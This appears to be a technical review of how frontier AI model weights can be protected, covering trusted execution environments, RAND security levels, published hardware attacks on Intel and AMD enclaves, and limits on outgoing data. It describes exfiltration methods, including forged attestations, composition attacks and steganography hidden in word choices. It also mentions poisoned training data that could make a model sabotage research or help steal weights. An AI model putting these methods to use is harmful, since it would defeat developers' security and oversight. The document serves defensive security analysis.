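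*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) extends the attack to many published designs by reducing their various disguises to a common set of basic operations and attacking that general form. The attack recovered the hidden structure and produced close copies of the protected models. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) concerns designs that prepare their random numbers in advance. Reusing such numbers is generally dangerous because, if the TEE adds the same one to two inputs, the GPU can subtract one disguised input from the other and calculate the exact difference between the original inputs.

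A frontier model trained from scratch may have no close public relative, which would make the comparison with public weights harder. But relying on an attacker not finding another way to undo the disguise is a weak basis for security. Partial protection stops someone who copies the GPU's memory without studying it, but does not reliably stop a skilled attacker who controls the host. RAND's SL4 conditions do not allow lightly disguised weights outside the TEE.

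Speed is also a weaker reason to protect only part of a model than it used to be. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept entire models inside the TEE of a small computer with a phone-type chip by letting the TEE take temporary control of the chip's AI accelerator. Compared with an unprotected version, the wait for the first token grew by 5 to 28%, and the model then wrote 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. The weights were in unencrypted memory, so this design stops a user who has taken over the device's operating system but not one who probes its memory chips.

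### Scrambling the memory layout

CloakLM, a system by Jain and colleagues, leaves the weights in plaintext but makes a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to interpret. It loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in 2-megabyte pieces. The inference program has a map of where everything is, so it runs normally. CloakLM also fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

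Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models of 8 to 30 billion weights and found no measurable slowdown during inference. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest. To test the protection, they copied the GPU's memory and tried to put the pieces back in order, using a known question and answer to check each attempt. They could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

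The attacker in this test tried different orders until one worked. A better attacker might use statistical patterns to guess which pieces belong together, since each 2-megabyte piece still holds about a million 16-bit weights. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, a delay that matters little to an intruder who has gone unnoticed for months.

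CloakLM is meant to defend against attackers who can record the link or read raw GPU memory but cannot get into the server's software. It does not stop someone who controls the operating system, hypervisor or firmware, because that person can read the map. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". RAND wants trusted hardware to shut out attackers who control the host, so CloakLM cannot replace a TEE.

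It might still be useful alongside one, because scrambling the plaintext weights in an H100's memory would make them harder to extract for a laboratory that managed to open the chip's package. Jain and colleagues suggest this combination but have not tried it. Their tests used L40S GPUs, which have no confidential mode.

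## Can weights stay protected during training and research?

Today's tools can only partly protect weights during training and research. A TEE can protect the copies of a model that answer users' questions, but a developer also keeps copies for training, fine-tuning, research and backup. A thief needs only one copy in plaintext so, as RAND points out, a single less secure copy exposes the weights however good the rest of the security is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, whose design covers only inference, also warn that insecure backups may defeat it.

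### Where the other copies come from

During training, software saves checkpoints at regular intervals so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a full copy of the weights at that moment, and the last few are nearly as capable as the finished model. Fine-tuning then produces more versions. Researchers load the weights onto their own servers to study them, and operations staff copy them to new data centres.

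At SL2, RAND accepts that a developer may have lost track of some copies of the weights. The developer must either block copies that break the storage rules or search its network for them regularly. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places. Training, research and production may each have a copy, but employees cannot make another on their own.

A developer may also discover only after training that a model needs strong protection. Nevo proposes small pilot facilities that could handle inference but not the main training run, partly so that developers could move such models there in an emergency. The move would protect a model from then on, but it would not help if someone had already copied the weights from the training servers.

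### Two ways to protect a model before release

Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline two options for protecting weights before a model is deployed. The developer can train on ordinary servers with extra security, encrypt the finished weights, and immediately destroy the plaintext. Or it can train inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so they never exist in plaintext outside it. Training inside a TEE could deny the developer's own staff access to the weights from the first day of training.

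Training on ordinary servers is easier because the training software stays the same and engineers can look inside a run that goes wrong. But the weights remain readable for the weeks or months that training takes. RAND argues for trusted hardware on the assumption that a capable state will eventually control one of the developer's servers, and that could as easily be a training server as an inference server. Destroying the plaintext after training does not remove a copy that an intruder has already taken. The developer also has to find every checkpoint, cache and backup, and cannot prove that it has found them all.

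Training in a TEE removes this exposure, but nobody has published a test of it at frontier scale. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured a moderate slowdown, but only on a single server with eight GPUs. A frontier run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers that constantly exchange data, and confidential mode disables the fast direct route and the profiling tools that the run would otherwise use.

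The rules for audited code would also need to change. RAND's SL4 conditions describe a program that runs inference and outputs only the model's response. A training program also has to save checkpoints, so an auditor would have to confirm that every checkpoint leaves the TEE encrypted. Training code probably changes more often than inference code, and each change produces a new fingerprint to approve.

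RAND's plan for SL5 relies mainly on the isolated network to protect weights during training. Before the weights leave that network, the developer would load them into the proposed tamper-resistant device, the only storage device allowed to carry them out. The device's hardware would limit how anyone could fine-tune the model inside it. This combination looks more achievable than full-scale confidential training, but the device does not yet exist, and an intruder on the isolated network could still find unencrypted weights there.

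### Working with weights that nobody can read

RAND suggests three kinds of interface for staff who, from SL3 upwards, may use the weights but not read them.

The strictest option offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. For everyday use, one function accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions. The first runs an input through the model and returns the results of the final layer. The researcher scores those results elsewhere and works out how they should change. The second function takes these corrections, called gradients, and passes them back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. This lets the researcher train the model towards a chosen goal without seeing its weights.

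Deciding which functions are safe is harder than checking that none of them copies the file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position. One call reveals almost nothing, so a reviewer who judged each call separately would see nothing wrong, but a short program can request every position in turn. At a million calls a second, it would have all 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 in about 32 days.

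RAND's other example is code that runs the model with any loss function the researcher supplies and returns the result. A loss function scores how badly a model is doing, and some common loss functions have to read the weights because they penalize large values. An engineer could write one that returns the value of the first weight, then change it to return the second.

A more flexible interface lets researchers run any code next to the weights but limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests a yearly total below 1% of the weights' size. For example, a server could have one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. A researcher looking for the parts of a model that respond to chemistry questions could scan every layer and receive a short table of results. A full recording of the model's internal activity might exceed the limit, so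 the researcher would have to write code that summarises it first. The method depends on the weights being much larger than anything researchers need to extract, so RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

The last interface is an isolated room where engineers can run any code and see unlimited output. The computers have no outside connection, and guards keep storage devices from going in or out, so people leave with only what they can remember or write on paper. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to expand. It also expects that checking people for hidden digital devices will get harder.

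RAND would let up to 100 people use the interface with capped output and up to 50 use the isolated room. Many existing tools fit none of the three interfaces, because popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) gives users full access to the weights. A developer would have to rewrite those tools or move the work into the isolated room. RAND appears to be turning SL3 into a formal standard, since NIST (2026) lists a talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a July workshop.

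These rules also affect outside safety testers. RAND bars third-party services from accessing the weights at SL3, and bars third parties from the protected installation at SL4. RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. It proposes shared definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which differ in how much of the model's inner workings a tester can see.

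Black-box testers need only the model's answers, so they can use the reviewed functions. White-box testers could send their code to the developer, who would run it with access to the weights and return a capped amount of output. The testers would have to trust the developer to run the code unaltered. In principle, attestation could solve this by proving which program the TEE ran.

### The Weight Enclave

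Thiergart and colleagues combine isolation with strict control of code. Their SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, though encrypted lines can join several buildings, including researchers' offices. The Weight Enclaves are isolated networks within that network, each confined to one building.

| Activity | Where it happens | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability on protected models | Weight Enclave | Developer tests and signs all code first |
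| Experiments written and run by AI models | Wider SL5 network | Confined machines with few privileges |
| Work on lower-risk models | Wider SL5 network | No direct access to protected weights |
| Receiving data from outside | Separate staging area | Screening before the data moves further |

Inside the enclave, the standard forbids interactive coding, in which a researcher types a line, looks at the result and decides what to type next. This is stricter than the rule for RAND's isolated room, where engineers may run whatever they like. Operations on protected models or their keys may also need approval from two people. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a custodian who has passed the highest of the standard's five levels of vetting.

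Thiergart and colleagues designed these rules mainly for a developer whose AI models do much of its research. A protected model designs an experiment inside the enclave, but the experiment runs outside it. The developer can then try many programs without a full human review of each, and a harmful program has no direct access to the weights.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so the developer has to limit how much it sends. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a high-level plan for less capable models to carry out.

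This division works best for experiments that don't use the protected model's weights. Someone testing a new way to fine-tune that model still has to work inside the enclave with signed code. If an experiment outside the enclave trains a new model that turns out to be dangerous, its weights will already exist in a less protected place. The developer would have to predict before each large experiment whether the resulting model will need an enclave.

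Training also requires a lot of incoming data, some of which may come from an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues warn that malicious data could cause a model to sabotage research or help someone steal protected weights. They require screening the data but say that current methods cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

### Training across several sites

A developer may want to train one model in several data centres because no single site has enough power or chips. Under the SL5 standard, it can build an enclave at each site but cannot connect the enclaves directly by network. Any transfer above the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by courier.

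Distributing a finished model this way is slow but manageable, since Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on one drive. Training is much harder because the sites usually process different data and combine their gradients after every step. A model with 2.8 trillion weights has one gradient per weight, so a full set at 2 bytes each takes up 5.6 terabytes. If a step takes 30 seconds, the sites need to combine their gradients 2,880 times a day, but a daily courier allows only one exchange.

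A faster network link would solve the problem for training but weaken security, because a link that can carry a full set of gradients every 30 seconds can carry a full set of weights just as quickly. The enclave's speed limit is there to prevent the weights from being copied out that fast, even when every other defence has failed.

Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rules. They leave open whether long-distance links can be secured against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and ask for new training methods in case the links can't be secured. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with gradients exchanged once a day on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each site could spend much of the day generating attempts on its own, but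 the copies of the model would diverge between deliveries.

RAND's version of SL5 is even harder to reconcile with training at several sites. It allows at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, including on physical media. One 5.6-terabyte set of gradients would use up more than nine years of that allowance. RAND makes an exception for weights inside its tamper-resistant device, but does not settle how such devices could keep weights synchronised during training. Until someone solves this, a developer following either scheme would probably have to train at one site.

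### The cost to researchers

The main objection to protecting weights during research is that researchers need to inspect models quickly and without planning. At SL3, two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and sensitive actions need a security review first. At SL4, RAND also requires a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that handles the weights. An engineer who needs five such changes to find a fault could lose most of a week.

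RAND replies that narrow interfaces greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Most work with a model doesn't require reading its weights freely, so a developer can give many people safe functions and only a few people fuller access. This argument is convincing for running a model and for routine fine-tuning, but less so for interpretability or for diagnosing a failed training run, where researchers often don't know in advance what they need to see.

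AI agents could make it easier or harder to protect weights during research. They reduce the number of people who need access, and a restrictive interface is less of a burden when agents write the code. But an agent can produce new code in minutes, so waiting a day for each approval means far more lost experiments for an agent than for a human researcher.

Nevo recommends developing the security tools now without necessarily using them, and argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months may be optimistic for research. A developer whose tools all assume free access to the weights would have to replace many of them in that time, while its competitors carried on as before.

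### When the key is lost

Under RAND's policy of irrecoverable keys, a developer could permanently lose access to a model if the chip holding the key fails or a fire destroys the server. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues aims to keep models available as well as secret, but it allows accelerators to erase sensitive data when they detect an attack. A false alarm could therefore erase a key stored on the accelerator, and a saboteur might set off the alarm deliberately.

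The policy still lets the developer keep several encrypted copies, each with its own key in a different place. With two copies, if each had a 2% chance of becoming unreadable in a year and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.04%. The failures would not be independent if a faulty update erased the keys at every site, so the developer should update the sites at different times. Each extra copy gives attackers another target and needs the same guards, isolation and trusted hardware as the first.

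Repairs would be slower too. At SL5, RAND forbids connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in a live service. If the developer has destroyed the plaintext left over from training and can't decrypt the remaining copies, it would have to train the model again. Before destroying the plaintext, the developer should check that at least two separately protected copies decrypt.

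## Can the trusted hardware itself be broken?

Yes, researchers broke both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP in 2025 and 2026, sometimes with a circuit board that costs less than $200 in parts and sometimes with software alone. Intel and AMD can patch most of the software flaws. The physical attacks exploit the way their processors encrypt memory, which an update cannot change, so for now a developer has to keep attackers away from the machines.

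### Listening to the memory bus

A processor's TEE encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or interfere with the traffic.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for DDR4, an older kind of server memory, for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Their attack, Battering RAM, followed a 2024 attack called BadRAM that Intel and AMD had fixed in software. The interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The team could then read and change memory protected by SGX, Intel's older TEE. The attack also compromised SEV-SNP.

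In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue passively recorded encrypted DDR4 traffic and built a dictionary that matched the ciphertext to plaintext. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two attacks' interposers at $50 to $1,000, with WireTap's the more expensive. Intel acknowledges that both attacks can expose SGX's attestation keys.

A few weeks later, in October 2025, the WireTap researchers extended their work to DDR5, the newer memory in servers that run TDX and current versions of SEV-SNP. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, spent less than $1,000, using second-hand instruments, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls the method a "three-minute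 attack". The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

TEE.fail works because the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise the repeat without being able to decrypt it. For example, if a program stores "yes" or "no" at one address, someone who has worked out which ciphertext means "yes" can read every later answer there. Signing software repeatedly picks values from a small table, and its choices depend on the secret key. Chuang and colleagues recognised these choices in the ciphertext and recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

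Intel's original SGX for PCs did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, too little for even a small language model. Intel weakened the encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

Chuang and colleagues took the key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign an attestation for any software on any computer. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's "ciphertext hiding" was on at the time. It stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form, but it doesn't stop someone from tapping the wires.

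### From one broken chip to everyone's weights

NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the processor's TEE, so a forged processor attestation undermines it too. The GPU's attestation shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. The confidential virtual machine is supposed to establish that this GPU is doing the work. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel attestation and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model program that passed NVIDIA's checks with no TEE protecting it.

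Reading a model's weights directly from the memory bus would be much harder. The cipher encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, each holding eight 16-bit weights. Few of those blocks repeat, so an observer could not build a useful dictionary matching encrypted blocks to their contents, and a thief would do better to try to steal the key.

Suppose a thief buys a server with the same type of processor as the developer's and extracts its attestation key. The thief has also copied the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from cloud storage, and has a stolen login that can send requests to the key management service (KMS). The thief writes an attestation containing the approved image's fingerprint, which is not secret, and their own public key, then signs it with the extracted key. The signature is valid and the fingerprint is correct, so the KMS sends the data key. The thief decrypts the weights without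 touching any of the developer's servers.

The security of the weights therefore depends on every chip whose attestation the KMS would accept, including chips the developer has never seen. Moving the KMS into the TEE, as RAND's SL4 conditions in effect require, does not remove this dependence if TEEs pass the key to one another, because a forged attestation would make the thief's machine look like another TEE entitled to the key.

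A KMS can block this theft by accepting requests only from a list of known processors, but someone with an interposer on a listed server may have another method. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain system that keeps a shared master key inside TEEs. Without forging anything, they extracted one machine's private key from its TEE and used it to obtain the master key. The one-time private key that decrypts the KMS's reply is similar, so an attacker might be able to extract it the same way.

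### Dropping writes

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that goes further by interfering with DDR5 memory instead of only observing it. The paper lists parts costing $159, and the designs and code are public. Like TEE.fail, the attack requires control of the host and brief physical access to the machine.

The processors' memory encryption lacks freshness, meaning that the processor cannot check whether data it reads from memory is the latest version. DDRop exploits this by preventing selected writes to memory from taking effect. The old contents stay in memory and still decrypt correctly, so the processor keeps using out-of-date data.

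On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in plaintext and then restore its original state. The victim's attestation looked the same afterwards. On an AI server, that memory would contain any weights still on the CPU side, along with the session keys that protect traffic to the GPUs. A KMS check for debug mode would not have caught this attack, because the attacker turns debug mode on after the key has arrived.

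The team also gave a malicious virtual machine the fingerprint of a legitimate one. The chip then signed a valid attestation for it, so the attacker didn't need to steal a signing key. Intel offers a stricter setting called cryptographic integrity, which blocks the debug attack but not the forged fingerprint. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

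### Who is responsible for physical protection?

Intel and AMD do not promise to stop these attacks. AMD's response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps its earlier position that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. Both companies took the same position on DDRop.

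AMD has gone beyond its stated scope at least once. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it provides firmware fixes for a physical attack on its security processor, even though it calls the attack out of scope. That decision was easier because firmware could fix the problem.

RAND's first condition for SL4 is that the TEE itself protects against physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's TEEs do not, so a developer who follows the wording strictly cannot meet SL4 with either one.

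The usual reply is that data center security can provide the protection the chip lacks. Guards and locked racks keep interposers out, tamper sensors reveal an opened server, and a list of permitted processors stops a thief from using a machine elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where the hardware is or listing individual processors, and say several blockchain projects are adopting these measures. Intel says a platform's owner can prove during attestation which machines it controls.

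This is a reasonable answer, but it means the TEE protects the weights from a physical attacker only as long as the guards keep that attacker away from the hardware. Under RAND's rules, a developer could not count the TEE and the guards as separate layers against such an attacker and would have to find another layer.

How well it works also depends on who owns the building.

At its own site, the developer decides who enters, can inspect servers on delivery, and knows exactly which processors belong on the list. The main remaining dangers are insiders and interposers fitted before delivery. TEE.fail and DDRop need both control of the host's software and access to the hardware, so the developer can make these attacks harder by never giving one person both. A state agency could still get both by recruiting a technician and exploiting an unknown flaw in the hypervisor.

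Large cloud companies guard their data centres well against strangers, but their own technicians can open the servers. Confidential computing was meant to remove customers' need to trust the cloud company, and these attacks partly restore it. The developer no longer has to trust every remote administrator but does have to trust the people who maintain the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a government could compel access to the hardware. That might rule out a data centre in a country whose government the developer thinks is likely to steal the weights.

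On a customer's premises, the developer has no guards, and the customer may be the one trying to steal the weights. The customer can control the software, open the server and take as long as it likes. A list of permitted processors doesn't help, because the customer's machine has to be on it. Only tamper protection built into the server could make up for the lack of guards, and it would have to erase the key before an attacker reached the memory bus. Without such protection, a developer should assume that a capable customer can get the weights.

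Even with a list, the KMS must be sure that its reply goes to the permitted machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with TLS, the usual encryption for internet traffic. An attacker could show the client a genuine server's attestation while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design encrypts the reply with a key named in the attestation, so a diverted reply should be unreadable as long as the matching private key stays in the TEE. A developer should still test its own version against these attacks.

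### Attacks that need only software

Guards can't stop a remote attacker who has taken over the host, and RAND's argument for trusted hardware is mainly about this kind of attacker. Researchers published several attacks that work from a compromised host in 2026, most of them on SEV-SNP.

Two of these attacks interfere with SEV-SNP as it starts. AMD's security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and who may use it. In Fabricked, from April, a malicious BIOS (the motherboard's built-in start-up software) keeps the security processor's writes from reaching this table. The chip reports a successful start, but the hypervisor can read and change the memory of any confidential virtual machine, and can forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says the attack works every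 time. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a malicious one.

AMD released firmware updates for Fabricked, but a separate flaw allowed nearly the same result. In *Mior* (2026), a team at ETH Zurich diverted the security processor's writes to a device it controlled, which left part of the real table blank. The team used a graphics card because it could return the expected values if the security processor checked them. All 1,000 attempts to read and write a protected machine's memory succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). An attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a suitable device, such as one of the many graphics cards in AI servers.

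Two other attacks don't involve the table. StackWarp lets the host shift a protected program's stack pointer, which marks where the program keeps its working data. The attacker can use this to run code inside the virtual machine. Skyfall recovers data that the processor leaves in its cache when the hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start. Researchers used it to obtain a disk-encryption key, though they had changed the test machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could step the machine forward to the same point. The data key for a model's weights would pass through the processor similarly.

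For TDX, most of the recent findings come from reviews that Intel took part in. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues examined features Intel had added since the first version in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). They found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser problems, SecurityWeek reports. The most serious vulnerability affected live migration, in which the host moves a running virtual machine to another server. During the move, a malicious host could make the machine debuggable and read everything in it. In a separate review, published by Intel, Microsoft considered 29 possible attacks and confirmed six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's basic guarantee of confidentiality and integrity.

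| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it yields | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (SEV-SNP, January 2026) | Control of the host, with hyperthreading on | Code running inside the virtual machine | Microcode from July and October 2025 |
| Migration flaw (TDX, February 2026) | Control of the host, and a virtual machine that allows migration | The machine's memory in plaintext | Updated TDX firmware |
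| Fabricked (SEV-SNP, April 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Access to memory, forged attestations | Firmware updates |
| BadFuse (SEV-SNP on Milan processors, May 2026) | Control of the host and the ability to install old firmware | Forged attestations for any firmware version | No update can replace a stolen seed |
| Mior (SEV-SNP, November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Access to memory, forged attestations | AMD firmware from August; platform firmware due to reach server makers in December |
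| Skyfall (SEV-SNP, November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Register contents and some memory | Microcode from August; platform firmware due to reach server makers in November |

The list of known attacks is longer for SEV-SNP than for TDX partly because of which product outside researchers chose to study, so it does not show that TDX is safer. Likewise, a short list for NVIDIA would not show that its products are safer, because its closed software is hard to study. None of these attacks breaks the GPU's own barrier, but an attacker inside the confidential virtual machine does not need to break it.

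### Which flaws can a patch fix?

A patch protects the weights only if the KMS withholds keys from unpatched machines. Cloud companies can install patches quickly. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, for example, say that Google has already applied the protection against Fabricked. But an attacker may run an unpatched machine on purpose, so attestations include the firmware version, and the KMS can require a recent one.

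AMD enforces this with a chain of hashes, which are calculations that nobody can reverse. Each chip contains a secret seed. To produce the signing key for a firmware version, the chip hashes the seed repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. In a simplified example, version 20 gets the result of 235 hashes and version 21 gets the result of 234. Version 20 cannot compute the 234-hash result from its own, so it cannot sign as version 21.

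The BadFuse attack defeats this protection on Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in old firmware that AMD had listed in 2021. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly blocked writing to them, which allowed Shen and Qin to extract the seed. Anyone who has the seed can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. New firmware cannot help because the seed is fixed in the chip. A developer can respond by having the KMS reject Milan processors, including those in its own servers.

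Patches also arrive late. ETH Zurich told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before the public heard of it. A state that had found the flaw on its own could have used it during those months, and earlier if it already knew. Given how long such flaws usually stay secret, TEEs probably contain other undisclosed flaws now.

Stopping the memory-bus attacks requires new processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption on current chips. Software inside the TEE can avoid some of the patterns that TEE.fail exploits, but The Hacker News reports that such countermeasures are likely to be expensive. They also would not restore freshness, and DDRop exploits the lack of it. A complete fix would have to combine the stronger encryption of the original SGX with the memory capacity of a modern server, which Chuang and colleagues say needs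 further research.

Intel's announced plans do not yet include a way for processors to detect stale memory. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the company will concentrate on TDX and add protected connections to other devices, quantum-resistant cryptography and better attestation, but gives no dates. An accelerator that decrypted the weights itself, as in the Ascend-CC design, would keep them out of the exposed memory slots.

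## What can still leak when the hardware holds?

Even if nobody breaks the TEE, weights can leak through a bug in the approved program or through the model's answers, a few bits at a time. A thief can also do without the weights by training another model on those answers or stealing the methods that produced the original.

### Turning the approved code against its owner

A TEE keeps outsiders away from a program, but the program still has to read what they send. An inference server may accept long prompts, images, documents and settings, and it needs code to interpret each of them. Suppose the code that reads settings reserves space for a hundred and never checks how many arrive. A user who sends more might overwrite nearby memory and get their own instructions to run inside the TEE. By then, the key service has already released the key. A new attestation would still look correct, because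 the fingerprint describes the software as it was at launch.

The attacker can then read the plaintext weights and send them out as a reply. The reply travels over the encrypted connection to the attacker's own account, so someone watching the network can see how much data leaves but not what it contains.

Audits reduce the number of such bugs. The special-purpose hardware that RAND wants on outside connections at SL4 would also stop many malformed messages, because it accepts only basic requests for inference or training. It would not stop an attack that uses an ordinary-looking prompt.

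In a composition attack, the host changes the order in which the accelerator runs approved operations, so it needs no bug. The multiplication inside each layer may be enough for this attack. For example, with weights of 0.5 and −1.2, inputs of 1 and 0 give 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1.2) = 0.5, which is the first weight. Inputs of 0 and 1 give the second. Normally, the result goes to the next layer and nobody outside sees it. A host that could choose the inputs and order the accelerator to send the result out as an answer would get the weights for one input per request. A layer with 8,000 inputs would take 8,000 requests.

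Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies in the SL5 standard. The accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved order of tasks. In this example, it would reject the command to send a result after the first layer, because the second layer should run next. The order is harder to specify in a real service, because the number of users, the length of their prompts and the parts of the model in use keep changing. The firmware must also check where each task reads and writes. Otherwise the host could keep the approved order but point the last step, which sends out the answer, at a block of weights.

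The other remedy is fused kernels, in which the developer merges the small operations into a few large programs, so the host can no longer request a multiplication on its own. This also leaves much less to verify, since fifty separate operations can form about 98 quadrillion sequences of ten, while five fused programs can form fewer than 10 million.

Neither remedy can stop the weights from influencing what leaves the TEE, because every answer depends on them. At best, the developer can show that nothing leaves except the model's answers.

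### How much data may leave?

An attacker who controls the inference program can hide weights in the model's answers, a technique called steganography. Where "big" and "large" would both fit, the program could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The text looks normal, but an accomplice with a user account can read the bits from it.

The simplest defence is to cap all outgoing data. A cap far enough below the size of the weights works however well the thief hides them, even if nobody notices the attempt. Limits on each account are weaker because a thief can open thousands of accounts, so RAND's SL4 cap covers all continuous connections together. It relies on hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth.

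The table applies RAND's figures to a 1-terabyte model with 500 billion 16-bit weights. A thief who copied only 4 bits of each weight could still have a good model, so RAND advises developers to assume a 4-bit copy, which here is 250 gigabytes. The last column assumes stronger compression, to about 72 gigabytes. Both columns assume the thief uses the whole allowance.

| Limit | Data per year | Time to leak 250 GB | Time to leak 72 GB |
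|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour from one server (SL3 example) | 3.5 GB | 71 years | 21 years |
| 1% of the weights' size a year (SL3 example) | 10 GB | 25 years | 7 years |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 50 GB | 5 years | 17 months |
| Fifty researchers with 1 GB a month each (SL3 example) | 600 GB | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 50 GB a month from the isolated network (SL5) | 600 GB | 5 months | 6 weeks |

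RAND describes the hourly limit as about 100 bits per second, but it works out to about 890 bits (111 bytes) per second, so RAND probably meant bytes.

The researchers' quotas are much looser than they look because an attacker could combine them. One researcher would need more than 20 years to take the 4-bit copy, but an attacker who controlled all fifty accounts could do it in five months. To stay within 1% a year, the fifty researchers would have to share 10 gigabytes annually, or about 17 megabytes each per month. The SL5 allowance is also twelve times the SL4 cap for a model of this size. At SL5, RAND relies instead on an isolated network with no continuous outside connection for this data, and on requiring several people to approve anything that leaves.

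The 72-gigabyte figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged file and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with references to a shared table of typical patterns. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. It lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge.

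Their evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-weight model compressed to 1.52 bits per weight scored 48.5% on the same test, where guessing gives 25%, though they repaired it with far less training. They suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160 times, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on a test of the repaired model.

Still, a developer should account for this possibility when setting a cap. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, and Brown and colleagues' result for the small model slightly exceeds that reduction. A model stored in 4 bits from the start can't be compressed as much further. At 1.15 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would still take up about 400 gigabytes, which would take about five years to leak under a 5% cap.

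### Who could work under a cap?

RAND's SL4 cap lets the 1-terabyte model send out 137 megabytes a day, or about 34 million tokens at 4 bytes each. In a company of 1,000 people, that is about 34,000 tokens per person, or roughly 50 pages of text a day, which is probably enough for most staff. AI agents can write far more, but the developer can keep most of their work inside the protected network.

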